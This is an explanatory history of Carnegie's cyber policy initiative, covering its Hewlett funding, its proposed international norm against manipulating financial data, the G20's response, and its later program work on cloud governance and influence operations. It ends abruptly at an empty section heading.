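# How Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program Grew from Its Cyber Policy Initiative

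## How the Cyber Policy Initiative began, 2014–2017

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Carnegie) is a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, with other centers in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded it in 1910. Its scholars publish research, brief officials and host unofficial talks between countries. In 2014 Carnegie began a small study of whether states could agree to limit cyber attacks. The study grew into the Cyber Policy Initiative, and in March 2017 Carnegie made it part of a new Technology and International Affairs Program, which also covered artificial intelligence and biotechnology.

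A program at Carnegie is a standing department with a broad field, such as nuclear policy. An initiative is a group that works on one subject, and a project usually has a single aim. Carnegie does not apply the words strictly. *Carnegie Appoints Expert for New Cyberpolicy Initiative* (2015), the press release about hiring the researcher Tim Maurer to help lead the cyber work, calls that work an "initiative" in the headline and a "project" in the first paragraph.

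### What governments had agreed by 2015

A cyber norm is a shared expectation, usually without legal force, about what states should and should not do with computer networks. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) describes norms as voluntary standards by which states can judge one another's activities and intentions.

The group that wrote the report had experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. It met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and agreed on 11 norms. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, or damage critical infrastructure that serves the public in breach of international law. They should not interfere with one another's computer emergency response teams, which deal with attacks, and they should help a state that asks for assistance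 when its infrastructure is under attack.

Alex Grigsby (2015) was lukewarm about the norms in *The 2015 GGE Report*, an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations. The United States had won the infrastructure norms it wanted, but governments define critical infrastructure very differently. Grigsby counted sixteen sectors in the United States, thirteen in Japan and nine in Germany. The American list includes film studios, so North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures probably counted as an attack on critical infrastructure. A rule that broad gives a government little idea of which targets to spare. Grigsby thought more highly of the duty to answer requests for help, since national response teams often left such requests unanswered for days.

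In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a narrower agreement that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. It did not cover military operations or ordinary spying. Governments now had a list of broad norms and this one specific promise, but they had said little in detail about offensive cyber operations, in which a state uses networks to disrupt, damage or manipulate another party's systems. Carnegie had chosen that subject more than a year earlier.

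### Four grants under one title

The money came from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation in California. In a March 2014 memo, *A Proposed Cyber Initiative*, Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer (2014) asked the foundation's board for $4 million a year over five years to build up cybersecurity as a field of policy research. They reported that some think tanks were taking an interest but none had worked out a framework for the subject, and they thought it too early to back any particular solution. They named five institutions as examples of who might develop a framework. The five included New America, the think tank from which Carnegie later hired Maurer, but not Carnegie itself. The foundation announced the $20 million effort in 2014.

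Carnegie's first grant nonetheless came on 15 July 2014, a week before the UN experts first met and almost fifteen months before Carnegie announced Maurer's appointment. The grant, the Hewlett Foundation's *For A Project To Survey Interest In Developing Norms For Cyber Warfare* (2014), was for $150,000. This was very little by the standards of Hewlett's cyber giving. According to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*, the foundation gave think tanks over $2.2 million that year, and it awarded $15 million each to Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. Hewlett renewed its support for Carnegie under the same title in 2015, 2016 and 2017.

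| Date of award | Amount | Term | What Carnegie was to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2014 | $150,000 | 12 months | The requirements, opportunities, obstacles and some of the main players for international limits on offensive cyber weapons, beginning in the United States |
| 16 March 2015 | None listed | 18 months | Kinds of restraint that leading states might accept, and a framework for adopting them |
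| 21 September 2016 | $120,000 | 4 months | The same, in nearly the same words |
| 27 April 2017 | $600,000 | 24 months | A clearer framework and process for adopting such principles |

The first grant funded a study of whether limits were desirable and feasible at all. The second funded a search for specific limits, on the assumption that some could be both. Its description calls the first round of interviews "promising" and lists three ways a limit might be established: one government could declare it alone, two could agree on it, or many could adopt it together. The 2017 description no longer mentions a search for acceptable limits and describes the work as designing the process for adopting them.

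The aim moved from "whether" to "how", though less neatly than the growth in money suggests. All four grant descriptions keep the phrase about desirability and feasibility. A framework for adoption appears as early as March 2015, when the first grant still had four months to run, and most of the shift came then. The 2017 grant paid for two years of work in a direction that Carnegie and Hewlett had already chosen. The descriptions record only what the funder intended to pay for, and do not prove that leading states were willing to accept anything.

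The four-month grant of September 2016 appears to have been bridge funding, since it began within a week of the second grant's expiry. The listed amounts total $870,000, but the true total is higher because Hewlett lists no figure for the second grant. In December 2018, the Carnegie Endowment (2018) announced a $2 million grant for the whole initiative, more than twice the listed total.

### The nuclear connection

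George Perkovich and Ariel Levite, the two scholars whom Maurer joined, had made their careers in nuclear policy. Perkovich was Carnegie's vice president for studies and had written the prize-winning *India's Nuclear Bomb*. Levite had spent 25 years in the Israeli civil service, according to the Belfer Center's *Ariel E. Levite*. The Carnegie Endowment's staff page, *Ariel (Eli) Levite*, lists a post as head of the defense ministry's bureau for international security and arms control, then five years as principal deputy director general for policy at the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. Levite joined Carnegie in 2008 and has remained in its nuclear program while also working on cyber policy.

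Hewlett had also funded Carnegie's nuclear work. From 2008 to 2014 it ran a Nuclear Security Initiative, which made 128 grants worth $24.7 million. ORS Impact's evaluation, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), names Carnegie as one of three "anchor" grantees and puts its share at $4.5 million, the largest of the three. The main success it credits to the partnership with Carnegie was a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear power plants. The vendors, which previously had no common principles on nonproliferation, environmental protection and good practice, agreed to a shared set. Some of the evaluation's praise came from interested parties, since 15 of the 35 people interviewed were grantees. Still, the code shows that Carnegie had recently helped competing parties write rules for their own conduct, which is roughly what Hewlett's cyber grants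 funded it to attempt with states.

The documents show that the same scholars moved from nuclear to cyber policy, that the same foundation funded both, and that money from Hewlett's nuclear budget went to its cyber budget. It is plausible that Carnegie won its cyber grant because of its nuclear record, and that someone consciously used the vendors' code as a model, but the documents do not establish either. Garcia and colleagues told Hewlett's board that the two initiatives were "unrelated". The grant sizes are consistent with that, since Carnegie's nuclear grants had averaged over $600,000 a year and its first cyber grant was only $150,000.

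Several people Garcia and colleagues interviewed also feared that defense officials were applying the nuclear framework to cyber threats without thinking, a mistake that two nuclear specialists might easily have made too. The interviewees thought the differences between nuclear and cyber threats made the framework unsuitable and perhaps dangerous.

### Testing the comparison

*Understanding Cyber Conflict*, edited by Perkovich and Levite (2017), collects fourteen essays that compare cyber operations with older weapons and episodes, including drones, precision-guided bombs, Pearl Harbor and the railways that sped Europe's armies to war in 1914. In the introduction, the editors describe long conversations with senior officials in seven countries, including Russia and China, who kept using historical analogies, good and bad. In early 2014 one of these contacts recommended an earlier American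 collection, *Cyber Analogies*. The editors revised four essays from it and commissioned ten more.

That date means Perkovich and Levite were already talking to officials about cyber policy some months before Hewlett's first grant. They thank the foundation for making the book possible, along with its president, Larry Kramer, one of the three signatories of the 2014 memo. They do not say which grant paid for the book.

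The editors, Perkovich and Levite, still rely on a good deal of nuclear thinking in their closing chapter, *Conclusions*. They worry about crises in which each side fears losing its forces unless it strikes first. In their most troubling case, a state hacks into a rival's nuclear command system only to gather intelligence. The rival finds the intrusion during a crisis, cannot tell whether it is spying or preparation for an attack, and comes under pressure to use its weapons while it still can.

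The comparison fails when the editors turn to arms control. Cold War treaties depended on verification by inspectors and satellites, which could count missiles. Governments develop cyber weapons out of sight, and almost every tool they use also has valuable civilian uses. The editors call verification "practically infeasible" for such technology. Violations are also hard to attribute. Investigators can usually trace a missile to the country that fired it, but tracing an intrusion takes time and often depends on secret sources that a government will not reveal. A state may therefore know that a rival has broken a rule but be unable to prove it.

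Deterrence has a related problem. A threat works only if the adversary knows about it, but a government that reveals how it could get into a rival's network lets the rival fix the weakness. There are also far more possible attackers than in the nuclear case, because cyber weapons are cheap to acquire. The editors find cyber weapons closer to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, since the effects of malicious software are hard to predict and can spread past the target. This comparison offers some hope, because states outlawed biological weapons in agreements of 1925 and 1972, though not every state has signed or obeyed them.

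The editors list norms last among seven objectives for managing cyber conflict, as something to develop "over time". They consider political and technical counterparts to arms control agreements worth pursuing but harder to achieve than better defenses. They do see some basis for norms, because the states with the strongest capabilities have so far held back from the most destructive uses. The possible reasons they give include fear of retaliation, the risk of exposing intelligence operations, and the chance that an attack will rebound on the attacker.

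In an essay that bears closely on that last reason, the historian Nicholas Lambert recounts how Britain planned before 1914 to wreck the German economy through its command of shipping and finance. Britain carried out the plan when war came but abandoned it within three months because the damage was spreading to British workers and firms and to neutral countries. The editors ask whether a cyber attack on a rival's banks would end the same way. If so, states have a selfish reason to refrain, and a norm built on that reason would depend less on inspectors. The same reasoning fits the initiative's later proposal to put financial data off limits, although the connection is an inference. In the book, Perkovich and Levite declined to recommend policies to governments, saying the field was changing too fast.

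### Maurer and the hackers states hire

On 7 October 2015, Carnegie announced Maurer's appointment to help lead work "focusing on developing norms for offensive cyberoperations", together with Perkovich and Levite. Hewlett had already awarded two of its four grants, and the first had ended, though Carnegie called the project new. The new element was Maurer, a specialist who had worked on cyber norms full time. At New America, Maurer had directed the Global Cybersecurity Norms and Resilience Project and headed research for the Cybersecurity Initiative.

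Maurer also brought contacts from outside arms control. He co-chaired the civil society advisory board of the Global Conference on Cyberspace and belonged to the research network of the Global Commission on Internet Governance. These contacts were probably as valuable as his expertise, because the study had to find out what governments would accept.

Maurer also arrived with a half-finished book on states that use hackers as proxies, meaning outsiders who act on a government's behalf or with its support. Proxies are a serious problem for any cyber norm. The UN experts had asked states not to "conduct or knowingly support" attacks on critical infrastructure, but a government that works through a criminal gang or a private contractor can deny having done either. Perkovich and Levite argued that as investigators get better at tracing attacks to governments, governments have more reason to use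 proxies. An essay by Florian Egloff in their collection compares the practice to privateering, in which early modern states let private ships raid their enemies.

Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries*, which came out in print in January 2018, treats states as entrepreneurs that sponsor and exploit hackers to project power, and classifies the resulting relationships. A review from Air University Press, the US Air Force's university press, judged the book excellent and well researched but thought the title misleading, since the main subject is cyber proxies and not mercenaries as such. Maurer had begun the research before joining Carnegie, so the book did not come out of the Hewlett survey, but it dealt with one of the main ways states could evade the limits the survey was meant to find.

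## How the initiative tried to turn research into international rules

Carnegie's researchers had no power to make rules, but they could pick a kind of attack that governments might agree to give up, draft a promise not to use it, and look for officials willing to adopt the promise. They did this most fully for a proposed norm against tampering with financial data, which they worked on from 2015 until at least 2020.

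### Why states follow a norm

The political scientist Martha Finnemore explained the theory of norms in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (2017), a short paper for the initiative. Finnemore uses the standard academic definition of a norm as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity." Because the expectation must be collective, nobody can create a norm just by announcing it. American officials argued against commercial cyber spying for some time, but Finnemore thinks a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other members of the G20 group of major economies agreed.

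The words "given identity" explain why governments obey rules they dislike. Governments want to keep their standing in a group, or they value its goals. Finnemore compares this to neckties and high heels, which most people would not choose but wear on occasions that require them.

A norm also has to specify who must do what. "Information ought to be free" is only a principle, because it assigns no duties. Specific duties are harder to negotiate, but once governments accept them, others can hold those governments to account. Finnemore advises people who promote norms to build on rules that states already accept and to consider carefully which institution should host a new one. Finnemore warns that failure may still be the most common outcome.

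The paper came out in November 2017, eight months after the financial-data proposal, so the proposal was not based on the published version. But Finnemore had drafted the paper for a meeting that February, and the proposal follows much of the same advice.

### Choosing a target

The researchers wanted a system that every major power would be afraid to damage. An attack on an electrical grid mostly hurts one country and perhaps its neighbors, but banks owe one another money across borders, so false records at one institution could bankrupt it and spread the losses abroad. Maurer and Nelson (2020), in *International Strategy to Better Protect the Financial System Against Cyber Threats*, point to the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008, which did damage far beyond the bank. An attacker cannot predict how far such damage will spread, and some of it may reach the attacker's own country.

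There was some evidence, though thin, that governments already saw this. According to a press report, the United States decided against hacking Saddam Hussein's financial systems. Russia had included protection for financial information systems in a 2011 draft treaty, which never took effect. China had worked to get its currency into the International Monetary Fund's reserve basket, and so had an economic stake in the system's stability.

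*Protecting Financial Stability*, the Carnegie Endowment's web page for the project, credits the idea to the former American official Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, who proposed a ban on altering financial data in 2010. Estonia urged the UN experts to pay special attention to the financial system in 2014. Clarke's consulting firm observed in 2013 that arms control often starts with countries promising not to do things they never meant to do. Carnegie's proposal relied on much the same reasoning.

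A few months after the project began, a robbery made the subject urgent. In February 2016, hackers tried to steal about $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank over a weekend through SWIFT, the network that banks use to send one another payment instructions. That was nearly half a percent of the country's annual output. They got away with $81 million, according to *Toward a Global Norm Against the Manipulation of the Integrity of Financial Data* (Maurer and Nyikos 2017). A later article, *The Global Cyber Threat to Financial Systems* (Maurer and Nelson 2021), puts the amount that disappeared at $101 million.

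Carnegie began with a modest request that the G20 start work on cybersecurity in finance. The group's finance ministers and central bank governors did so on 18 March 2017. In the G20's *Communiqué* (2017), they warned that malicious use of computers could "endanger financial stability" and promised to make financial institutions more resilient. They also asked the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, to survey existing rules by October. According to the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, the ministers had made no commitments on the digital economy at their July 2016 meeting.

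It is hard to say how much of this was Carnegie's doing. The theft had given the ministers their own good reason to act, and Gulf Times' *G20 vows to jointly fight bank hacking*, which draws on a draft seen by Reuters, presents the robbery as background to the pledge. The ministers were also cautious. The draft omitted an earlier reference to enhanced security requirements for financial services.

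### What Carnegie asked governments to promise

The ministers had promised to defend banks against hackers, but had said nothing about their own governments' hackers. Nine days later Carnegie published a white paper asking the G20's heads of state to fill that gap. Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017) summarized it in *Towards a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*. They proposed two commitments:

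- No state may "conduct or knowingly support" deliberate tampering with the integrity of any financial institution's data or algorithms, whether in storage or on the move.
- As far as its laws allow, a state must respond promptly when another state asks for help in stopping such manipulation, if the activity comes from or passes through its territory or if its citizens are responsible.

They also expected states to implement existing security standards, so that banks would not rely on a treaty-like promise for protection and neglect their own defenses.

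The first commitment takes its verbs from the UN norm on critical infrastructure. It is narrower than that norm because it covers only the integrity of data, meaning whether records are correct. But it also applies in war, whereas the UN norms were for peacetime. Lawyers disagree about whether data count as an "object" that the laws of war protect, and the United States regards whatever sustains an enemy's war effort as a possible target, which could include banks. A direct promise would have settled the matter for financial data without first resolving the legal dispute.

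The proposal covered only the integrity of data. Security specialists distinguish integrity from confidentiality, which an attacker breaches by stealing information, and from availability, which an attacker disrupts by knocking a service offline. Maurer and colleagues argued that corrupted records do more harm than stolen secrets and are technically harder to deal with than an interruption. A bank knows when it has gone offline, but it may not notice that its ledger is slowly being altered. A 2017 study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the Carnegie Endowment quotes, warned that such changes would also spread into the backups. The law can make repair even harder, since many payments become final once they settle. In a discussion-paper version of the proposal, Maurer and colleagues also called manipulation a greater danger to the system as a whole than theft, so the Bangladesh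 robbery, though a useful warning, was not quite the kind of attack they feared most.

The narrow wording probably also had a diplomatic advantage. States had already knocked banks offline, as Iran did between 2011 and 2013. A ban on interrupting service would have condemned that recent conduct, whereas most governments could comply with a ban on falsifying records without changing their behavior. The two-page brief *Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (2017) suggested that the G20 could commission a report on whether to add availability later.

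The duty to cooperate was meant to get around the problem of attribution, which Perkovich and Levite had treated as one of the main obstacles to cyber arms control. Normally the victim has to prove who attacked it. Under the proposal, the victim would only have to show that the activity was passing through another country and ask for help. The other government would then have to act or explain why it would not. This would make proxies less useful, since a government could no longer escape all responsibility by blaming private criminals. But a reluctant government could still evade the duty by saying that a request was not "appropriate" or that its laws did not permit a response.

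Maurer and colleagues wrote that a few states "relatively detached from the global economy" could attack banks and would probably ignore the promise. But the states that accepted it would be more united and have clearer grounds for retaliating.

### What the G20 adopted

Carnegie then campaigned for the proposal. Maurer and Nyikos wrote a version for G20 Insights, a series of policy briefs aimed at the group. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, gave the opening remarks at a launch event in June 2017, and executives from JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America joined the panel (Carnegie Endowment, *Launch*, 2017).

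The G20's leaders did not adopt the proposal. They made no promise to leave financial data alone and accepted no duty to help one another when someone tampered with it. In the G20 Leaders' Declaration (2017), issued in Hamburg on 8 July, they acknowledged the danger to financial stability, welcomed the Financial Stability Board's progress and looked forward to its survey. The accompanying action plan repeated the ministers' commitment to resilience, according to A&O Shearman's *G20 Leaders Outline Action Plan Following Hamburg*.

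Maurer and Nelson later described a division within governments that may help explain this. Finance ministries and central banks look after resilience, diplomats negotiate norms, and security agencies run hacking operations, and in most countries they have little contact with one another. In 2016 the G7, a smaller club of rich democracies, set up one cyber group for finance officials and another for diplomats, but by 2020 the two had never met. The Financial Stability Board left the term "cyber attack" out of its 2018 glossary because it sounded like a national security matter, outside a central bank's mandate. Carnegie had gone to the G20 because it was the natural forum for financial stability, but the finance officials who did most of the G20's work could not make commitments for their countries' armed forces.

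Some politicians and governments did take up parts of the idea. In November 2018 two members of the US Congress, the Republican Edward Royce and the Democrat Jim Langevin, asked the Treasury and State Departments to seek a G20 statement condemning attacks on financial institutions. An American financial industry body made the same request two weeks later. Britain's attorney general declared in 2018 that hostile cyber operations against the stability of the financial system would breach the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, and Australia agreed in 2019. Also in 2019, the Dutch government said that an operation with very serious financial effects might count as a use of force. By 2020, some states in UN talks were naming finance as a sector that deserved special attention.

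None of these governments accepted Carnegie's two commitments, and their legal statements were interpretations of existing law. It is also unclear whether Carnegie persuaded them.

Maurer and Nelson reviewed major incidents from 2011 to 2020 and found no public evidence linking a state to the manipulation of financial data, apart from North Korean attacks that wiped disks at institutions in South Korea and Chile. This supports the claim that most states were holding back. But they had been holding back before Carnegie made its proposal, so the review cannot show that the proposal changed their behavior. The review was also limited to public evidence, and victims would be likely to miss slow, subtle falsification.

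### The 2020 strategy

By 2020 the project had grown well beyond a single norm. Maurer and Nelson consulted more than 200 people in governments, finance and universities, took on the World Economic Forum as a partner, and produced 32 recommendations with 44 supporting actions, mostly for the years 2021 to 2024. The 2017 promise survived as "a more ambitious proposal" that states could consider. The main recommendations asked for less:

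| Area | What Maurer and Nelson recommended |
|---|---|
| Coordination | Each G20 government should bring its financial and security officials together; the G7 should open its finance cyber group to more countries |
| Resilience | Banks should keep protected copies of their data; governments should rehearse attacks that falsify records |
| Norms | Leaders should continue to hold back from attacking financial institutions; governments should say how international law applies; UN members should name finance as critical infrastructure |
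| Response | Governments should make threats to finance an intelligence priority and share what they learn with allies |
| Help for poorer countries | The G20 should create a single mechanism for training and assistance, ideally with the International Monetary Fund in the lead |

The most tangible result was a set of practical guides for financial institutions that lack large security teams. Carnegie launched them in 2019 with the International Monetary Fund, SWIFT and others, before the strategy in which Maurer and Nelson asked the G20 to encourage their use. By 2020 they were available in seven languages. Several other recommendations also extended what was already happening. Britain, Australia and the Netherlands had begun to explain their legal positions, American banks had an initiative for storing protected copies of data, and most states were already leaving financial records alone.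 Further progress on any of these would therefore be weak evidence that officials were following Carnegie's advice.

### Using the market

The initiative's second method was to give companies a commercial reason to improve security, which did not require rival governments to agree. Maurer and Nelson give SWIFT as an example of how this can work. After the Bangladesh theft, which had also led the G20 to order a survey of regulations, SWIFT wrote security standards into its contracts. Banks now have to declare whether they meet the standards, and other banks can consider this when deciding whether to deal with them. Meeting the standards has in effect become a condition of using the network.

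In the other, older example, several of Microsoft's largest customers, including major financial firms, told the company around 2002 to make its software more secure or risk losing their business. Bill Gates then told employees that security was the highest priority. Both cases are good evidence that customers and networks can force improvements, but no evidence that a think tank can create that pressure, since the companies acted on their own and Microsoft did so more than a decade before the initiative existed.

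Levite tried to apply this thinking to supply chains. A phone or a power-station controller contains parts and software from many companies in many countries, and any of those companies, or a government pressuring them, could insert a backdoor. Levite (2019), in *ICT Supply Chain Integrity*, proposed obligations for governments and companies. When the Carnegie Endowment launched the paper, it described the aim as restoring confidence in technology products and keeping the world market from fragmenting. Levite wanted the rules to include measures to win companies over and "reward compliance". The Endowment's summary of the paper treats supply chains as more than a cybersecurity problem and includes quality control, product safety, counterfeiting and export licenses, which companies already have reasons to care about.

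The approach suits companies better than governments. A supplier that can prove its products are clean may win customers from one that cannot. An intelligence agency that plants a back door gains information, while the supplier loses sales. Levite recognizes this by including obligations for governments, but that again raises the problem of getting states to keep their promises.

Cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power and storage from a large provider, raised a different problem. A small bank that moves its systems to Amazon or Microsoft will often get better security than it could afford on its own, but if thousands of banks do the same, a failure at one provider could hit all of them at once. Maurer and Nelson recommended that providers and banks hold joint exercises and that regulators publish findings on how well the market was helping customers move to the cloud, so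 that buyers could judge the costs and benefits. Levite also led a separate project on the cloud. He, Pellerano and colleagues acknowledge funding from Microsoft, the Hewlett Foundation and Carnegie's trustees, and say that Microsoft's experts helped them understand the industry. Carnegie's policy bars donors from approving drafts or influencing findings, but Microsoft has a large stake in how the cloud is regulated.

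Levite also worked on insurance, which gives customers a reason to be careful because insurers can charge careless ones more. But insurers need good data on past losses to set prices, and Maurer and Nelson conceded that such data were scarce and that threats were changing quickly.

### States that ignore the rules

The initiative also tracked what governments had agreed to. Its Cyber Norms Index lets users compare the exact wording of international texts going back to 2007, which helps diplomats check whether a phrase is new. The Carnegie Endowment's *International Cybersecurity Norms* describes the index as a partnership with the United Nations. The index doesn't show whether states that signed the texts have stopped hacking.

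The main objection to the initiative's work on norms was that states could agree to them and then ignore them, and people inside the initiative raised it themselves. *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020), which Maurer co-wrote after a workshop with about three dozen specialists, noted that Russia reportedly attacked Ukrainian critical infrastructure after UN experts, including one from Russia, had agreed in 2015 that states should not do such things. The next UN group failed to agree on a report in 2017. The norms were voluntary, states were secretive about what they did, and nobody had spelled out what a government would gain by complying or lose by refusing. The paper called for research comparing specific norms with how states really behave.

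Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the objection much harder to answer. Maurer, who had by then worked on cybersecurity in the US government and returned to Carnegie, addressed it in late 2023 in *Is Russia Changing the Rules of Cyberspace?*, an episode of Carnegie's podcast Europe Inside Out. He found it "rather sobering" that Russia had been so active in the negotiations yet seemed to care very little about the rules. But he argued that the rules still had value because the world would be more peaceful if other countries followed them, and that Russia's conduct gave those countries more reason to set an example.

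This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a broken rule is worthless. Maurer and Nelson had earlier cited the 1929 convention against counterfeiting money, which most states have respected for nearly a century even though North Korea and a few others have not. The comparison is less reassuring in Russia's case. In 2017 Maurer and colleagues had expected the violators to be outsiders with little stake in the world economy, whom the major powers could unite against, but Russia was a member of the G20 and had a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. According to Finnemore, norms influence states that care about their standing in the group, and a government willing to invade its neighbor has already accepted a great deal of damage to its standing.

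On the podcast, Maurer said that many countries define critical infrastructure so broadly that "everything is critical, in which case nothing is critical". Grigsby had made a similar complaint in 2015. Maurer wondered whether governments could agree again on a few targets that are almost purely civilian, such as hospitals and water facilities. He did not mention banks, although he had noted earlier in the conversation that hackers had targeted Ukraine's financial institutions during the conflict.

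## The broader program of 2017 and its work on disinformation

Carnegie announced the Technology and International Affairs Program on 27 March 2017, the day it published its financial-data proposal. Perkovich was to lead the program, which the Carnegie Endowment (2017) presented as an extension of the Cyber Policy Initiative into AI and biotechnology. Denis McDonough, Barack Obama's last White House chief of staff, joined as a senior fellow. Carnegie started a program on economics and strategy at the same time, and its president, William Burns, linked the changes to the "hugely disruptive" political events of the previous few years.

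### What Carnegie planned and whom it hired

In July Carnegie hired Katherine Charlet as the program's first director. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017), Charlet and Perkovich would continue the cyber work, which Levite and Maurer still co-directed, and "launch initiatives on artificial intelligence and biotechnology". Four months after the announcement, the cyber work had leaders and a grant, but the work on artificial intelligence and biotechnology was still only planned.

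Charlet was also a cyber specialist and had just been the Pentagon's acting deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy. The Carnegie Endowment's *Katherine Charlet* lists biotechnology and AI among Charlet's other subjects. Charlet had a degree in molecular biology but had worked mostly on security policy in government.

By 2020 the program's balance had shifted, though not as planned. In the Carnegie Endowment's *2020 Annual Report*, an interviewer tells the trustee Maha Ibrahim that the "tech and cyber program" has grown through new work on cloud governance, international standards and norms, and disinformation. The list omits AI and biotechnology, although Ibrahim brings up AI in reply. Cloud governance and norms had grown out of the cyber work, and the main new subject was disinformation, which Carnegie had not mentioned in 2017.

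### Hewlett's money

Cyber also had the most dependable funding. On 13 November 2018, Hewlett awarded the initiative its two-year, $2 million grant, more than three times the annual rate of the previous one. The money was for general support rather than for a single project, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. It was to pay for recruitment, public events, a podcast and explainer videos, and to help the initiative reach people in Silicon Valley, where Carnegie had just opened an office.

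The Carnegie Endowment (2018) committed to raising matching funds, which would have doubled the total to $4 million, but did not name the other donors. Its *Technology and International Affairs* page gives some idea of who funded the work. The page's undated list of supporters, which covers both the program and the initiative, includes Bank of America and Standard Chartered, the foreign ministries of Australia, Estonia, Germany and the Netherlands, and technology companies such as Microsoft, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter.

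The Hewlett Foundation gave the initiative another $1.1 million on 16 November 2020, $1 million on 2 February 2021, and $250,000 on 8 September 2023. Each grant ran for two years, and with the 2018 award they total $4.35 million. The 2023 grant was probably smaller because Hewlett planned to leave the field. The foundation held its last meeting of cyber grantees that fall and closed its Cyber Initiative after ten years. *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the foundation's own account, concedes that Hewlett cannot prove how much of the growth in cyber policy it caused. The foundation thinks its grants helped create interest in the field and also benefited from it.

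### Directors, and the end of a name

The program had three directors in its first five years. Charlet left to become Google's director for data governance in September 2019, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top cybersecurity official is latest administration figure to join Google* (2019). Michael Nelson, who had worked at Microsoft and had set up the public policy office of the internet company Cloudflare, took over that December and stayed until June 2021, according to a copy of his LinkedIn profile at Icebreaker Labs. Marjory Blumenthal, a technology policy researcher from the RAND Corporation, directed the program from 2021 to 2022, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Marjory Blumenthal*. The Quello Center's *Marjory S. Blumenthal* describes her time as director as an effort to strengthen the program's work on emerging technologies.

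Arthur Nelson and Jon Bateman now direct the program together. They probably began sharing the role after January 2024, when Carnegie still listed Bateman only as a senior fellow. Both built their careers in security. Nelson, who wrote the 2020 financial strategy with Maurer, had been the program's deputy director. Bateman had been an intelligence analyst and had helped write policy for military cyber operations at the Pentagon.

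Maurer left in 2021 to join the Biden administration. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Tim Maurer*, he advised Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas on cybersecurity and worked on the response to the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack. He also served on the National Security Council as director for technology and democracy. Maurer returned to Carnegie in 2023 as a senior fellow and has since left again, though Carnegie does not say when. Mayorkas is now a visiting scholar in the program.

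The name "Cyber Policy Initiative" seems to have faded after Maurer's first departure. Carnegie still used it for the November 2020 financial strategy, but Maurer returned to a post in the wider program rather than in the initiative he had directed. Hewlett used the name for its September 2023 grant, but the description was almost identical to the one from 2020, so Hewlett may have kept the name out of habit. Carnegie now calls the field "Cyber and Digital Policy".

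### A partnership with the platforms

In January 2020 the program launched the Partnership for Countering Influence Operations. An influence operation is an organized attempt to shape what an audience believes or does, often by deceptive means. The term is broader than disinformation, which is deliberately false content. A network of fake accounts that posts only true stories can still be an influence operation.

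Alicia Wanless and James Pamment, both nonresident scholars at Carnegie, were the project's first co-directors, and Wanless later led it alone. The Social Media Lab, a university research group in Toronto, announced on 24 January that it had joined. The other partners included Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, Mozilla, a security research center at Stanford, the Hewlett Foundation and the philanthropy of Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist.

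The case for working together was that nobody could study the problem alone. Platforms have the data and can remove accounts, academics know how to measure effects and are more credible than a company reporting on itself, and governments write the rules. Wanless and Pamment started with questions, such as how much influence operations change what people do and whether any countermeasures work, whereas the cyber researchers had started with a promise they wanted governments to make. Wanless and Pamment planned to collect their questions in a "Problem Book" and break them into pieces that researchers could investigate.

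Much of the project's early work was surveying who was doing what, which policies people had proposed and how platforms' rules dealt with manipulation. The project also supported Disinfodex, a searchable database of platforms' public announcements that they had removed disinformation campaigns. Fellows at a Harvard program built the database. The project also created a guild, now hosted by the organization Alliance for Europe, for investigators who wanted shared professional standards. In all, the project dealt with more than 1,000 people and organizations, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Partnership for Countering Influence Operations*.

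### Measuring the effects

In June 2021, Bateman, the Princeton political scientist Jacob Shapiro and three colleagues reviewed the research on influence operations for the Carnegie Endowment. They found that these operations can measurably change beliefs and behavior, but that the research did not yet answer policymakers' most pressing questions.

To fill some of the gaps, Carnegie's Partnership for Countering Influence Operations and Shapiro's group at Princeton, the Empirical Studies of Conflict Project, brought together more than 40 researchers from North America, Europe and Latin America. They formed three working groups and produced six studies. The Partnership's measurement page summarizes results from this work, several of which were awkward for the platforms.

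Tamar Mitts, Nilima Pisharody and Shapiro followed 160 Facebook groups that discussed COVID-19 vaccines between April and September 2021. Facebook removed 36 anti-vaccine groups in that time. The researchers compared changes in the posts of Twitter users who had linked to the removed groups with the trend elsewhere. In the month after a removal, anti-vaccine rhetoric among these users rose by 10 to 33 percent. The removals may still have done good overall, since the study tracked the people most involved rather than those who might otherwise have come across the groups on Facebook. But a company that counts only what it deletes from its own site will miss any rise in anti-vaccine rhetoric on other sites.

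A study of the mass account removals after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 found that interest in Gab, a lightly moderated network, rose and stayed higher, and that posts there contained more hate speech and more talk of voter fraud. Another team found that YouTube had removed about 34 percent of the anti-vaccine content they tracked in the United States but only 9.8 percent in Brazil.

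Another research team followed 200 journalists in Brazil on Twitter for five months in 2021. The team manually confirmed over 8,300 tweets as direct attacks and reported that women received more than twice as many offensive messages as men. However, the sample had 133 women and 67 men, so a raw count would show a ratio of about two to one even if everyone were attacked equally often.

### Getting at the data

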